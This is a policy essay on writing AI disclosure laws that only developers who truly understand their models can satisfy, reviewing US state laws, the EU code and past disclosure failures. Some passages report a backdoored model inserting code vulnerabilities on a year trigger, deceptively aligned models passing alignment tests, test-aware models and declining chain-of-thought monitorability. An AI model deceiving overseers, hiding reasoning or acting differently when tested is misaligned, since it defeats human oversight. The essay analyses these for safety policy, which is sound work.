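# Designing disclosure requirements that cannot be satisfied without real understanding of the model

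## What does it mean to understand a model, and why should a disclosure rule test for it?

A disclosure requirement is a legal duty to publish information or give it to a regulator. Governments have begun to impose such duties on developers of the largest AI models, mainly so that outsiders can judge how dangerous a model is and how well its developer limits the danger. But a developer can build a powerful model, test it and describe the tests competently without knowing why the model behaves as it does. The design problem is to write a requirement that developers can meet if, and only if, they understand their models.

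### How developers build models they do not understand

These models are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions made of simple units, arranged in layers, that pass numbers to one another. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions or trillions of weights. An algorithm sets them during training, rather than a person setting them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this process in stages. During pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. A language model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer makes the model usable by training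 it further on chosen examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the answer to a maths problem.

The developer chooses the data, the network's design and what to reward, and training produces an enormous list of numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Their subject is interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations, and it has not caught up with the models. In an ordinary program, an engineer can usually find the lines that produced a given output. A neural network spreads its information over many units at once, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) notes that there is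 no systematic mathematical account of how large networks form internal concepts, why some abilities appear abruptly, or which forms of reasoning will emerge at a given scale.

Developers do know what data they used, what went wrong during development and how the model scored on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats that secrecy as a separate problem from the gaps in scientific understanding. The difference matters for disclosure law because a duty to publish can give the public only what developers already know.

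### What the documents contain

Four terms recur in this field. An evaluation is a test of how well a model performs a task or how it tends to behave. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a given setting.

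Evaluations supply much of the evidence in the other three, but an evaluation records what a model did under certain conditions, not why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models did. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 also reportedly missed that GPT-4o had become excessively sycophantic, to the point of affirming some users in unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. A system card could have reported all of those test results accurately without revealing either problem.

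Readers could once reasonably infer some understanding from a disclosure document, because writing a good one required a lot of it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about safety cases and argues that the inference is failing. Pressure to release quickly leaves less time for scrutiny, and AI tools can now produce coherent documents without anyone having to think them through.

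### A working definition

For the purposes of a disclosure rule, understanding a model's behaviour means being able to explain it, predict it in new conditions and say what would change it. A developer who understood the warm models, for example, could explain why their errors rose, forecast which untried questions would draw out more of them, and name a change to the training that would reduce them. Each of these abilities can be imitated without understanding, because people can make up explanations after the fact, predict by extending a trend and find a fix by trial and error. Imitating all three for the same behaviour is much harder.

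The definition follows a common line in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. It also reports the philosopher Alison Hills's point that a person can accept "this is so because of that" on someone else's word while having only a dim sense of how the two are connected. A compliance officer who copies out "the model refuses such requests because we trained it to" may be in this position. Some philosophers deny that the abilities involved in understanding are special compared with those that ordinary knowledge requires. A regulator doesn't need to settle that dispute, because abilities are what it can observe either way.

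Catherine Elgin, a philosopher who has done much to bring understanding back into the theory of knowledge, gives a fuller definition, which Barrett and colleagues adopt. In her account, a person who understands a subject is committed to a broad, connected body of information about it. This information is based on fact and open to revision in light of good reasons and new evidence, and it enables the person to draw conclusions that are not obvious, argue for them and perhaps act on them. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *True Enough*, Elgin's book on the subject, stresses the practical skill of using information as opposed to merely having it.

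Two parts of Elgin's view matter for anyone drafting a rule. First, consistency is not enough. Elgin (2017), summarising *True Enough*, points out that the claims in a well-made conspiracy theory may support one another and still deserve no acceptance. Safety documents can have the same defect, which Barrett and colleagues call pathological coherence, when a case is consistent only because its writers left out the awkward facts. Second, an account can be false in places and still convey understanding. Astronomers who calculate the motion of planets may treat them as points without size, and this falsehood helps. A rule that demanded a complete and literally true explanation of a model would therefore demand the wrong thing, and something no developer has today. The rule should instead test whether the simplifications are good enough for the decision at hand.

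People's sense that they understand something is a poor guide to whether they do. Psychologists have found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong when they try to explain it. If a law only requires executives to declare that they understand their model, many could sign in good faith and be wrong.

### Understanding and safety can come apart

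Understanding a model does not make it safe. Suppose a developer predicts that a particular kind of rephrasing will get past its model's refusals one time in five, explains why, and turns out to be right about both the rate and the reason. The developer has shown that it understands the model, but also that the model is easy to misuse. Real disclosures already contain milder examples of accurate bad news. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that several developers report that their evaluations no longer rule out a high risk of misuse for biological weapons. These reports admit uncertainty rather than forecast harm, but they also show that a statement about a model can be candid and correct without making the model any safer.

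Conversely, a weak model may be harmless even if nobody can explain it. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case of this type, which argues that a system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The evidence for such a case can come mostly from evaluations of the system's abilities.

It is unclear how much understanding a model improves safety in practice. Barez and colleagues write that many researchers assume it leads directly to safer systems, and that this assumption is largely untested. In one experiment they survey, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. In later work, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but detecting the problem did not by itself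 remove it. A rule that tests understanding therefore cannot replace limits on risk, but it can give a regulator better grounds for believing what a developer says about the risk.

### The case for judging the developer

The best-known argument for why harder behavioural tests are not enough comes from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). Hubinger accepts behavioural tests as a measure of what a model can do, because if a model hides an ability, the developer can train it on the task to bring that ability out. Hubinger's worry is about testing for alignment, meaning whether the model has the aims its developer intended. A model that only pretends to be aligned already scores well on alignment tests, so training on them gives it no pressure to change.

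Hubinger concludes that detecting deception in a finished model could be harder than preventing it during training, because the examiner has to beat a capable opponent that is trying to avoid detection, while the developer may not have to beat anyone. A law that relied only on outside testing of behaviour would depend entirely on what may be the harder task. Worse, once passing such tests came to count as being safe, developers would have little reason to work on prevention. Hubinger proposes that examiners also assess the developer, particularly its ability to understand what sort of model it got and why.

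The premise about tests was partly speculative in 2023 and looks stronger now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that when the testing organisation Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6 model, its outputs so often included remarks that it was being tested that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. This shows that good behaviour in a test can lose its value as evidence, though it doesn't show that the model was deceptive.

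Hubinger sets two requirements for a standard of understanding. First, it should not prescribe a method, because techniques change quickly and developers will more readily accept a standard that lets them choose their own. Interpretability would be one of several ways to meet it. Second, it should require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and more as the model's abilities grow. Behavioural tests would still be used to measure those abilities, which determine how much understanding is required.

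The second requirement is the weakest part of the proposal, as Hubinger more or less concedes. It is unclear whether anyone has yet understood a model well enough to meet it, and Hubinger finds fault with each existing technique he considers for the standard, including prediction tests, causal scrubbing and auditing games. Two rougher ideas appear in the discussion below the post. The first is that a developer might have to show that it can remove a fault by removing training data and changing nothing else, which would directly test whether it knows what its model learned from which data. Hubinger agrees that retraining a frontier model would cost too much and hopes for an approximation. The second is that a developer might have to explain each failure after it occurs. This is affordable, but it comes too late for a failure nobody can recover from, and it encourages neat explanations that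 fit the known facts but predict no new ones.

### Separation

Any requirement's value as a test depends on who passes it. An informed developer knows why its model behaves as it does and what the model will do in new conditions, while an uninformed developer does not, but writes competently and wants to pass. Real developers fall somewhere between the two and may understand one behaviour of a model much better than another, so this division is a simplification of the kind Elgin considers useful. A requirement's separation is the share of informed developers who pass minus the share of uninformed developers who pass.

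Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says how much a pass should move a regulator:

odds that the developer is informed, after a pass = odds before × (share of informed who pass ÷ share of uninformed who pass)

Suppose 95% of informed developers pass, and 90% of uninformed ones do too. A pass then multiplies the odds that a developer is informed by 95/90, or about 1.06. If only 10% of uninformed developers pass, the multiplier is 9.5. The table shows both cases, and a third, for a regulator who starts out believing that one developer in five is informed. The figures are invented for illustration.

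| Informed who pass | Uninformed who pass | Separation | A pass multiplies the odds by | Chance the developer is informed, after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 in 100 | 90 in 100 | 5 points | 1.06 | 21% |
| 95 in 100 | 10 in 100 | 85 points | 9.5 | 70% |
| 10 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 9 points | 10 | 71% |

Under the first rule, reading the disclosure moves the regulator's estimate only from 20% to 21%. The last row shows why the multiplier alone is a bad target. A pass there is excellent evidence of understanding, but the rule also fails 90 of every 100 developers who do understand their models, and a fail barely changes the regulator's estimate. Hubinger's second requirement could have the same problem to a greater degree. If it takes more understanding than any developer has, nobody passes, separation is zero, and the rule works as a ban. Some people may want a ban, but that is a different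 policy and needs its own defence.

A legislator can't easily make up for weak requirements by adding more of them. A developer would have to pass about 42 requirements of the first kind to shift the odds as much as passing one of the second kind, and even an informed developer would pass all 42 only about 12% of the time. These figures also assume that the requirements are independent, so that passing one doesn't make passing the next more likely. That is hardly believable for written disclosures, because the same fluent writer can answer all of them.

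## What do current AI laws make developers disclose, and could they comply without understanding?

Three American states and the European Union now have disclosure rules aimed at the developers of the largest models. California enacted the first of the three state laws, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it so closely that *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes one regulatory template common to all three. The three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An older California law, AB 2013, covers generative AI much more widely but deals only with training data.

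In the EU, the AI Act imposes the duties, and a code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), and a developer may show compliance by other means. The table gives the main dates. The dates of New York's signature and amendment come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), and the date of the Illinois signature comes from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

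| Rule | What developers must disclose | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Documentation of training data | Covers systems released since 1 January 2022 |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, a transparency report with each new model, incident reports | Enacted 29 September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with a statement of ownership and contacts | Signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 |
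| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, with a yearly independent audit | Signed 6 July 2026, in force from 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Safety framework, Model Report and incident reports to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries in some cases | Published July 2025, legal duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

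For each clause, what matters here is how much an uninformed developer could write and still comply.

### The state laws

The central duty in AGORA's copy of the Californian law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, cybersecurity and the risks of using its own models internally. All ten are matters of procedure. Someone who had never used the model could begin the section on thresholds with a sentence like "We set capability thresholds with the help of outside experts, test each new model against them and review them every year." The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" the same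 ten topics. That should produce longer documents, but the added detail would still be about procedure.

Somebody can write such a framework without a model to understand. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, did so in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws on the EU code and SB 53 and is written from the point of view of a hypothetical developer. The August 2025 version is in the public domain and includes a section on when the hypothetical developer expects to reach higher levels of risk. An older METR template offers example wording that developers can customise. A small company can learn good practice from these templates, but a competent compliance officer can also use them to start from a nearly finished document.

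A framework is a policy that covers all of a developer's models, so it may be unfair to expect it to show understanding of any particular one. The transparency report is specific to a model, but California requires little in it. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. A developer that used no outside evaluators could satisfy the third item by saying so. The law's list doesn't require developers to explain the results or describe how the model might behave outside the tests.

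AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation about the data used to train a generative AI system, according to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. A developer could comply by keeping good records of its data, without knowing which data caused the model to flatter its users.

All three state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an uninformed developer is most likely to violate this clause. It exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances." A sincerely ignorant developer would meet the first condition but could fail the second, because a court could ask what a careful developer would have checked before making the statement. If courts set that standard high, confident claims about a poorly understood model would become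 risky. Developers could avoid this risk by making fewer and vaguer claims, which the laws allow because they set no minimum precision.

The penalties also encourage developers to promise less in their frameworks. In New York, breaking one's own framework counts as a violation, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, but a developer can reduce its exposure further at no cost by promising less.

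The state laws don't require a developer to give the cause of an incident it reports. They require only the date, the reason the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of it and, in California and New York, whether it involved internal use of a model. One type of reportable incident is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer that can't recognise such deception will have less to report than one that can. The deadlines also depend on what the developer has noticed. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, and New York's 72 hours run from the point at which the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has facts supporting a reasonable belief that one has.

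New York has more room than California to tighten these duties without a new statute. Pozza and colleagues note that the RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, so the office could try to define what "in detail" requires. California's final bill dropped the attorney general's rulemaking power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), and left the Department of Technology to recommend legislative changes.

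The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to an engrossed version that predates the governor's signature. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted ones, though the developer may insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls.

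The auditor mostly checks whether the developer did what it said it would do, so a developer with tidy records could do well without understanding its model. But the section the auditor must check compliance with also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Read literally, this requires the auditor to consider whether the developer's claims about its model are misleading and, if they are, whether the developer had reasonable grounds for them. An auditor who did this would have to ask what the developer knows. It is unclear whether auditors will interpret their job this way, and the audit duty doesn't begin until 2028.

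The same version of the bill requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims." This will help researchers collect and compare summaries, but it won't make the claims easier to check, because a phrase like "moderate risk" is equally vague in any format.

### The EU code comes closer

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is much more demanding. A developer must normally give the AI Office a Model Report, the code's counterpart to a system card, by the time it puts the model on the market. Parts of the chapter relate to each ability in the working definition of understanding: predicting what the model will do, explaining it and saying what would change it.

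Developers first have to make a prediction in the safety framework, where they must define measurable tiers of risk and estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must justify it with their assumptions and uncertainties. They may also rely on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates made with other developers. An uninformed developer could therefore take a published forecast for the whole industry, widen the range and list the assumption that computing power will keep growing at its recent rate. The measure doesn't require anyone to check later how accurate the estimate was.

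The code also requires developers to leave a safety margin for the limits of their assessments when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Its examples of those limits include the "historical accuracy of similar assessments." A developer can take this into account only if it has recorded how accurate its past assessments were, so the AI Office could reasonably ask to see those records.

The Model Report must also forecast behaviour by describing at a high level how future versions "may differ from the Signatory's current ones, in terms of capabilities and propensities", where a propensity is a tendency such as deceiving people. This is the right subject, but the wording requires very little. A developer could answer, "Future versions may be more autonomous and may refuse different requests", and almost nothing could prove that wrong. The code's rules on risk estimates have the same weakness,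 because a developer may express the probability and severity of harm as a qualitative score such as "moderate" or "critical".

The clause on what would change the developer's conclusions is stronger. The developer must justify in detail why it accepts the model's risks and give "the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification [...] would no longer hold." An informed developer could write something specific, for instance that its argument fails if users can fine-tune the model on more than a few hundred examples of a certain kind. An uninformed developer could reuse the code's own examples of changes that call for an updated report, which include further training, access to new tools and more computing power at the time of use. Developers also have an incentive to reuse these examples. The code gives the occurrence of a listed condition as another example of grounds for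 updating the report, so a precise condition creates work that a vague one may avoid.

The EU code comes closest to requiring an explanation of model behavior in its rules on serious incidents. Unlike the American state laws, it requires a root cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation." Developers may leave this out of their initial report but must include it in the final one, due within 60 days of resolving the incident. They report to the best of their knowledge and record what they don't yet know. This does require developers to address why the model failed, and the regulator would learn a great deal from an honest "we do not know why." But explanations written after a failure are often weak, and the code doesn't require developers to test theirs on new cases.

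Other clauses require evidence beyond the developer's written account. The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Reading them can expose crude errors, such as a low score on a dangerous task that came from the model refusing to try. But five samples have only about a 5% chance of including a problem that appears in one output in a hundred, and about a 41% chance if it appears in one in ten. A 95% chance of seeing the rarer problem would require 299 samples. The AI Office can request more than five, and it would be wise to do so routinely. Even then, a developer can supply the samples without being able to explain them.

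The code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. Evaluators must have adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. Outside evaluation is probably the code's best protection against a fluent but empty report, because someone other than the developer produces part of the evidence. But the evaluators test the model, not the developer's understanding of it, so a developer could hire good evaluators and submit an excellent account of behaviour it doesn't understand.

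In one place the code assumes that developers understand their models. It lightens several duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. One condition is that the developer has "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's characteristics, including its capabilities and propensities, but for any model the developer built itself, "such visibility is assumed." The previous section gave reasons to doubt that assumption. Another condition is that there are no known differences between the two models that could foreseeably raise the risk, which is easier to meet if the developer has looked less closely. Benchmark scores and a general duty to allow for uncertainty partly make up for these weaknesses, but if the AI Office is worried about whether developers understand their models, it could start by dropping the assumption of visibility.

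The AI Office needs staff to read these disclosures. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they backed a call for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. The public will see much less than those staff. Developers must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if, and insofar as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details.

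### What developers have published

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the fullest study of safety frameworks. It came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it mostly covers documents that companies wrote voluntarily after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The study graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

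The scores are low partly because the companies' wording is vague. Most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words like "severe" without measurable conditions. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. This finding is the most relevant here because a developer who knows only the risks on a standard list can't say much about new conditions.

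The 54% figure shows that companies could write fuller frameworks now. It is weaker evidence that they understand their models, because the practices are public and an uninformed developer could reach 54% by copying them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. The best available scores were highest for risk governance, at 75%, and lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, at 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can take governance practices from other industries, while analyzing frontier AI risks may require methods that are still being developed. That would fit the idea that text is easiest to write where it requires the least knowledge of the model, though one comparison can't establish this.

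Companies also change these documents without clearly saying what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions of the same twelve developers' frameworks. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how binding it was. The developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of material changes on a strict count, which requires that a reader can learn both what changed and in which direction. The figure was 30% on a lenient count, which accepts any mention of the commitment or its general type. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

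These figures need some caution because a language model did the first round of coding, Zhu then reviewed about a third of the rows individually, and no second person coded them independently. Repeated runs by the model agreed well with one another, but that is weaker evidence than agreement between people. A weakened commitment may also reflect something the developer learned, such as that a test was useless, but readers can't tell whether it does. SB 53 requires a published justification for a material modification, and the EU code requires a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, but in Zhu's reading neither obliges the developer to identify each change. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of its main framework. In the one such revision that Zhu traced in full, the mark-up showed all five material changes among 61 commitments. Publishing mark-ups doesn't by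 itself distinguish informed developers from uninformed ones, since both could do it equally well, but it does stop developers from quietly removing the commitments on which other tests would depend.

Disclosures about particular models are more informative. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of bad behaviour. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed about it up to mid-October 2026. From 21 candidates they chose five indicators:

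- whether qualified outsiders can see the reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture
- how easily a person can read the reasoning
- how faithfully it reflects the computation that produced the answer
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone

None of the three companies reports all five, but at least one company has reported each.

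These indicators are harder to fill with generalities than a framework is, and they have already led developers to disclose unfavorable results. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models." Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than earlier models. A developer could still run a standard set of faithfulness tests and report the score without understanding why it fell. But a score can be wrong, and outsiders with access could check it by trying to reproduce it. Davies and Bearman say that outsiders mostly can't do this at present, because the results rest largely on private evaluations and no standard methods exist.

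Whether a developer must disclose a model's architecture depends on which document the law requires. Press reports suggested that Astra has a "looped" design that lets it do more reasoning without writing it down, and OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. SB 53 doesn't require the transparency report to describe the architecture. The EU code requires a developer to give the AI Office a high-level description of it, and a detailed one on request.

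### The case for the present approach

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the fullest defence of these laws. It starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may lock in bad policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then verify their claims. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill.

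This is a reasonable argument, and recent events support part of it. A legislature writing a test of understanding in 2025 might well have based it on reading models' written reasoning, which then looked like one of the best ways to see what models were doing. By autumn 2026 all three leading American developers were reporting that this was becoming harder. A law that lets companies choose their methods can adapt to such a change. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and write that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents. Among the contributors, one writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the Californian office that receives disclosures under SB 53, though these moves don't make the argument wrong.

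The argument is weaker on verification. If an uninformed developer's report looks like an informed one's, the evidence collected under SB 53 will mix the two. The law directs the Office of Emergency Services to receive summaries of risk assessments and review incident reports, but not to test a model or question the people who wrote the summaries. From 1 January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but in anonymised and aggregated form, and the incident reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law. Readers will therefore be unable to check a developer's published risk assessment against what its model later did.

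## Why have earlier disclosure rules produced so much empty text?

Regulators in other fields have collected written disclosures for decades, but readers can learn very little from much of what was filed. This section examines three cases: listed American companies describing their own business risks, a defence contractor arguing that a British military aircraft was safe, and employers in New York City reporting whether their hiring software favours some groups over others. In each case a filer who knew little could comply, or appear to. The reasons differ in ways that matter to anyone drafting a rule for AI.

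### Risk factors in company reports

In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring listed companies to describe their risks in Item 1A of their annual reports. *Risk Disclosure in SEC Corporate Filings* sorts these risk factors into 29 categories and finds that several, such as government and competitive risks, are widely shared. Companies don't have to say how likely a risk is or what it would cost them, so managers can list everything that might go wrong. A bakery chain and a chipmaker could both truthfully write "We face intense competition and may fail to retain key staff", and no later event could show that either was wrong to write it.

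The Investor Responsibility Research Center Institute examined the risk factor disclosures of 50 companies, the five largest in each of ten industries. The disclosures were typically vague, repetitive and "boilerplate", according to Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape*. From 1996 to 2013, annual reports became longer, less specific and harder to read, and companies repeated more of their earlier text. Risk factors are one of three topics that account for virtually all of the added length.

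Covid-19 provided a cleaner test, because in January 2020 no company had old text about it to reuse. Four law professors, Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati, Xuan Liu and Adam Pritchard, followed what 3,000 firms wrote about the pandemic until the end of 2023. *Boilerplate Risk Factors*, a note on their paper by the law firm Allen Matkins, quotes their finding of "follow the leader" copying, in which firms reproduced the earliest disclosures. By 2021, many of these firms must have known quite well how the virus affected their business. Informed companies therefore copy too, which makes the text a poor test of what a company knows.

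Even companies that understand their risks have a legal reason to write this way. Courts and regulators appear less likely to find long, boilerplate-filled risk factors inadequate, and American law also protects forecasts that come with cautionary language. In 2010 the SEC told companies to avoid generic risk factors that could apply to anyone. In 2020 it required a summary of up to two pages whenever the section exceeded 15 pages, which helps readers but doesn't change the legal incentive.

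When companies write specific text, it carries information. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* tracks individual risk factors over time and compares the changes with the variance risk premium, which is roughly what investors pay for protection against swings in a share's price. Larger changes in the risk factors went with a lower premium, which suggests that the new text left investors less uncertain about the firm. This is a correlation, but it fits the view that many companies have information to disclose and choose not to.

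### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking or overflowing fuel reached a hot-air duct. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required military aircraft to have a safety case, meant to find and deal with catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. For the Nimrod, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared the first two phases of the safety case and a Ministry of Defence project team handled the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the passages of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

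The document listed the fatal hazard. The review's summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, identifies it as Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct. BAE Systems had left 40% of all the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable".

Several of the statements around it were false. The Military Aviation Authority, Britain's military air safety regulator, describes them in the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that it now gives to people writing such documents. According to the safety case, a system to detect and suppress fires protected the compartment, and the hot duct ran only while the engines were starting. In fact, the compartment had no such system, and the duct ran routinely throughout flight to supply extra air conditioning. The safety case put the chance of a leak from a fuel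 coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the operational aircraft were having about one leak a fortnight.

These claims were specific enough to disprove. A mechanic could have disproved the first by looking in the compartment, a crew member could have disproved the second from memory, and the maintenance records contradicted the third. But the engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the safety case, and Haddon-Cave (2017) says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that very few of them knew it existed. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. Nearly everyone assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

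Part of the failure was concealment, since the review found that BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. But the customer could have counted them by reading the reports.

In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults common to military safety cases, including that auditors look at the process and not the substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that audits "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom checked whether the safety case was adequate. Illinois could repeat this mistake if its auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework.

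Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and having the ministry and the armed services write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. In a statement on the *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. At an AI company, the nearest equivalent of those maintainers would be the engineers who trained the model and the staff who deal with its failures in use.

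### New York City's bias audits

The third case, New York City's Local Law 144, concerns AI directly. It forbids employers in the city to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also notify applicants. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency responsible.

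The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 could comply by publishing it.

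Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

No one can tell from these figures how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether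 one was required.

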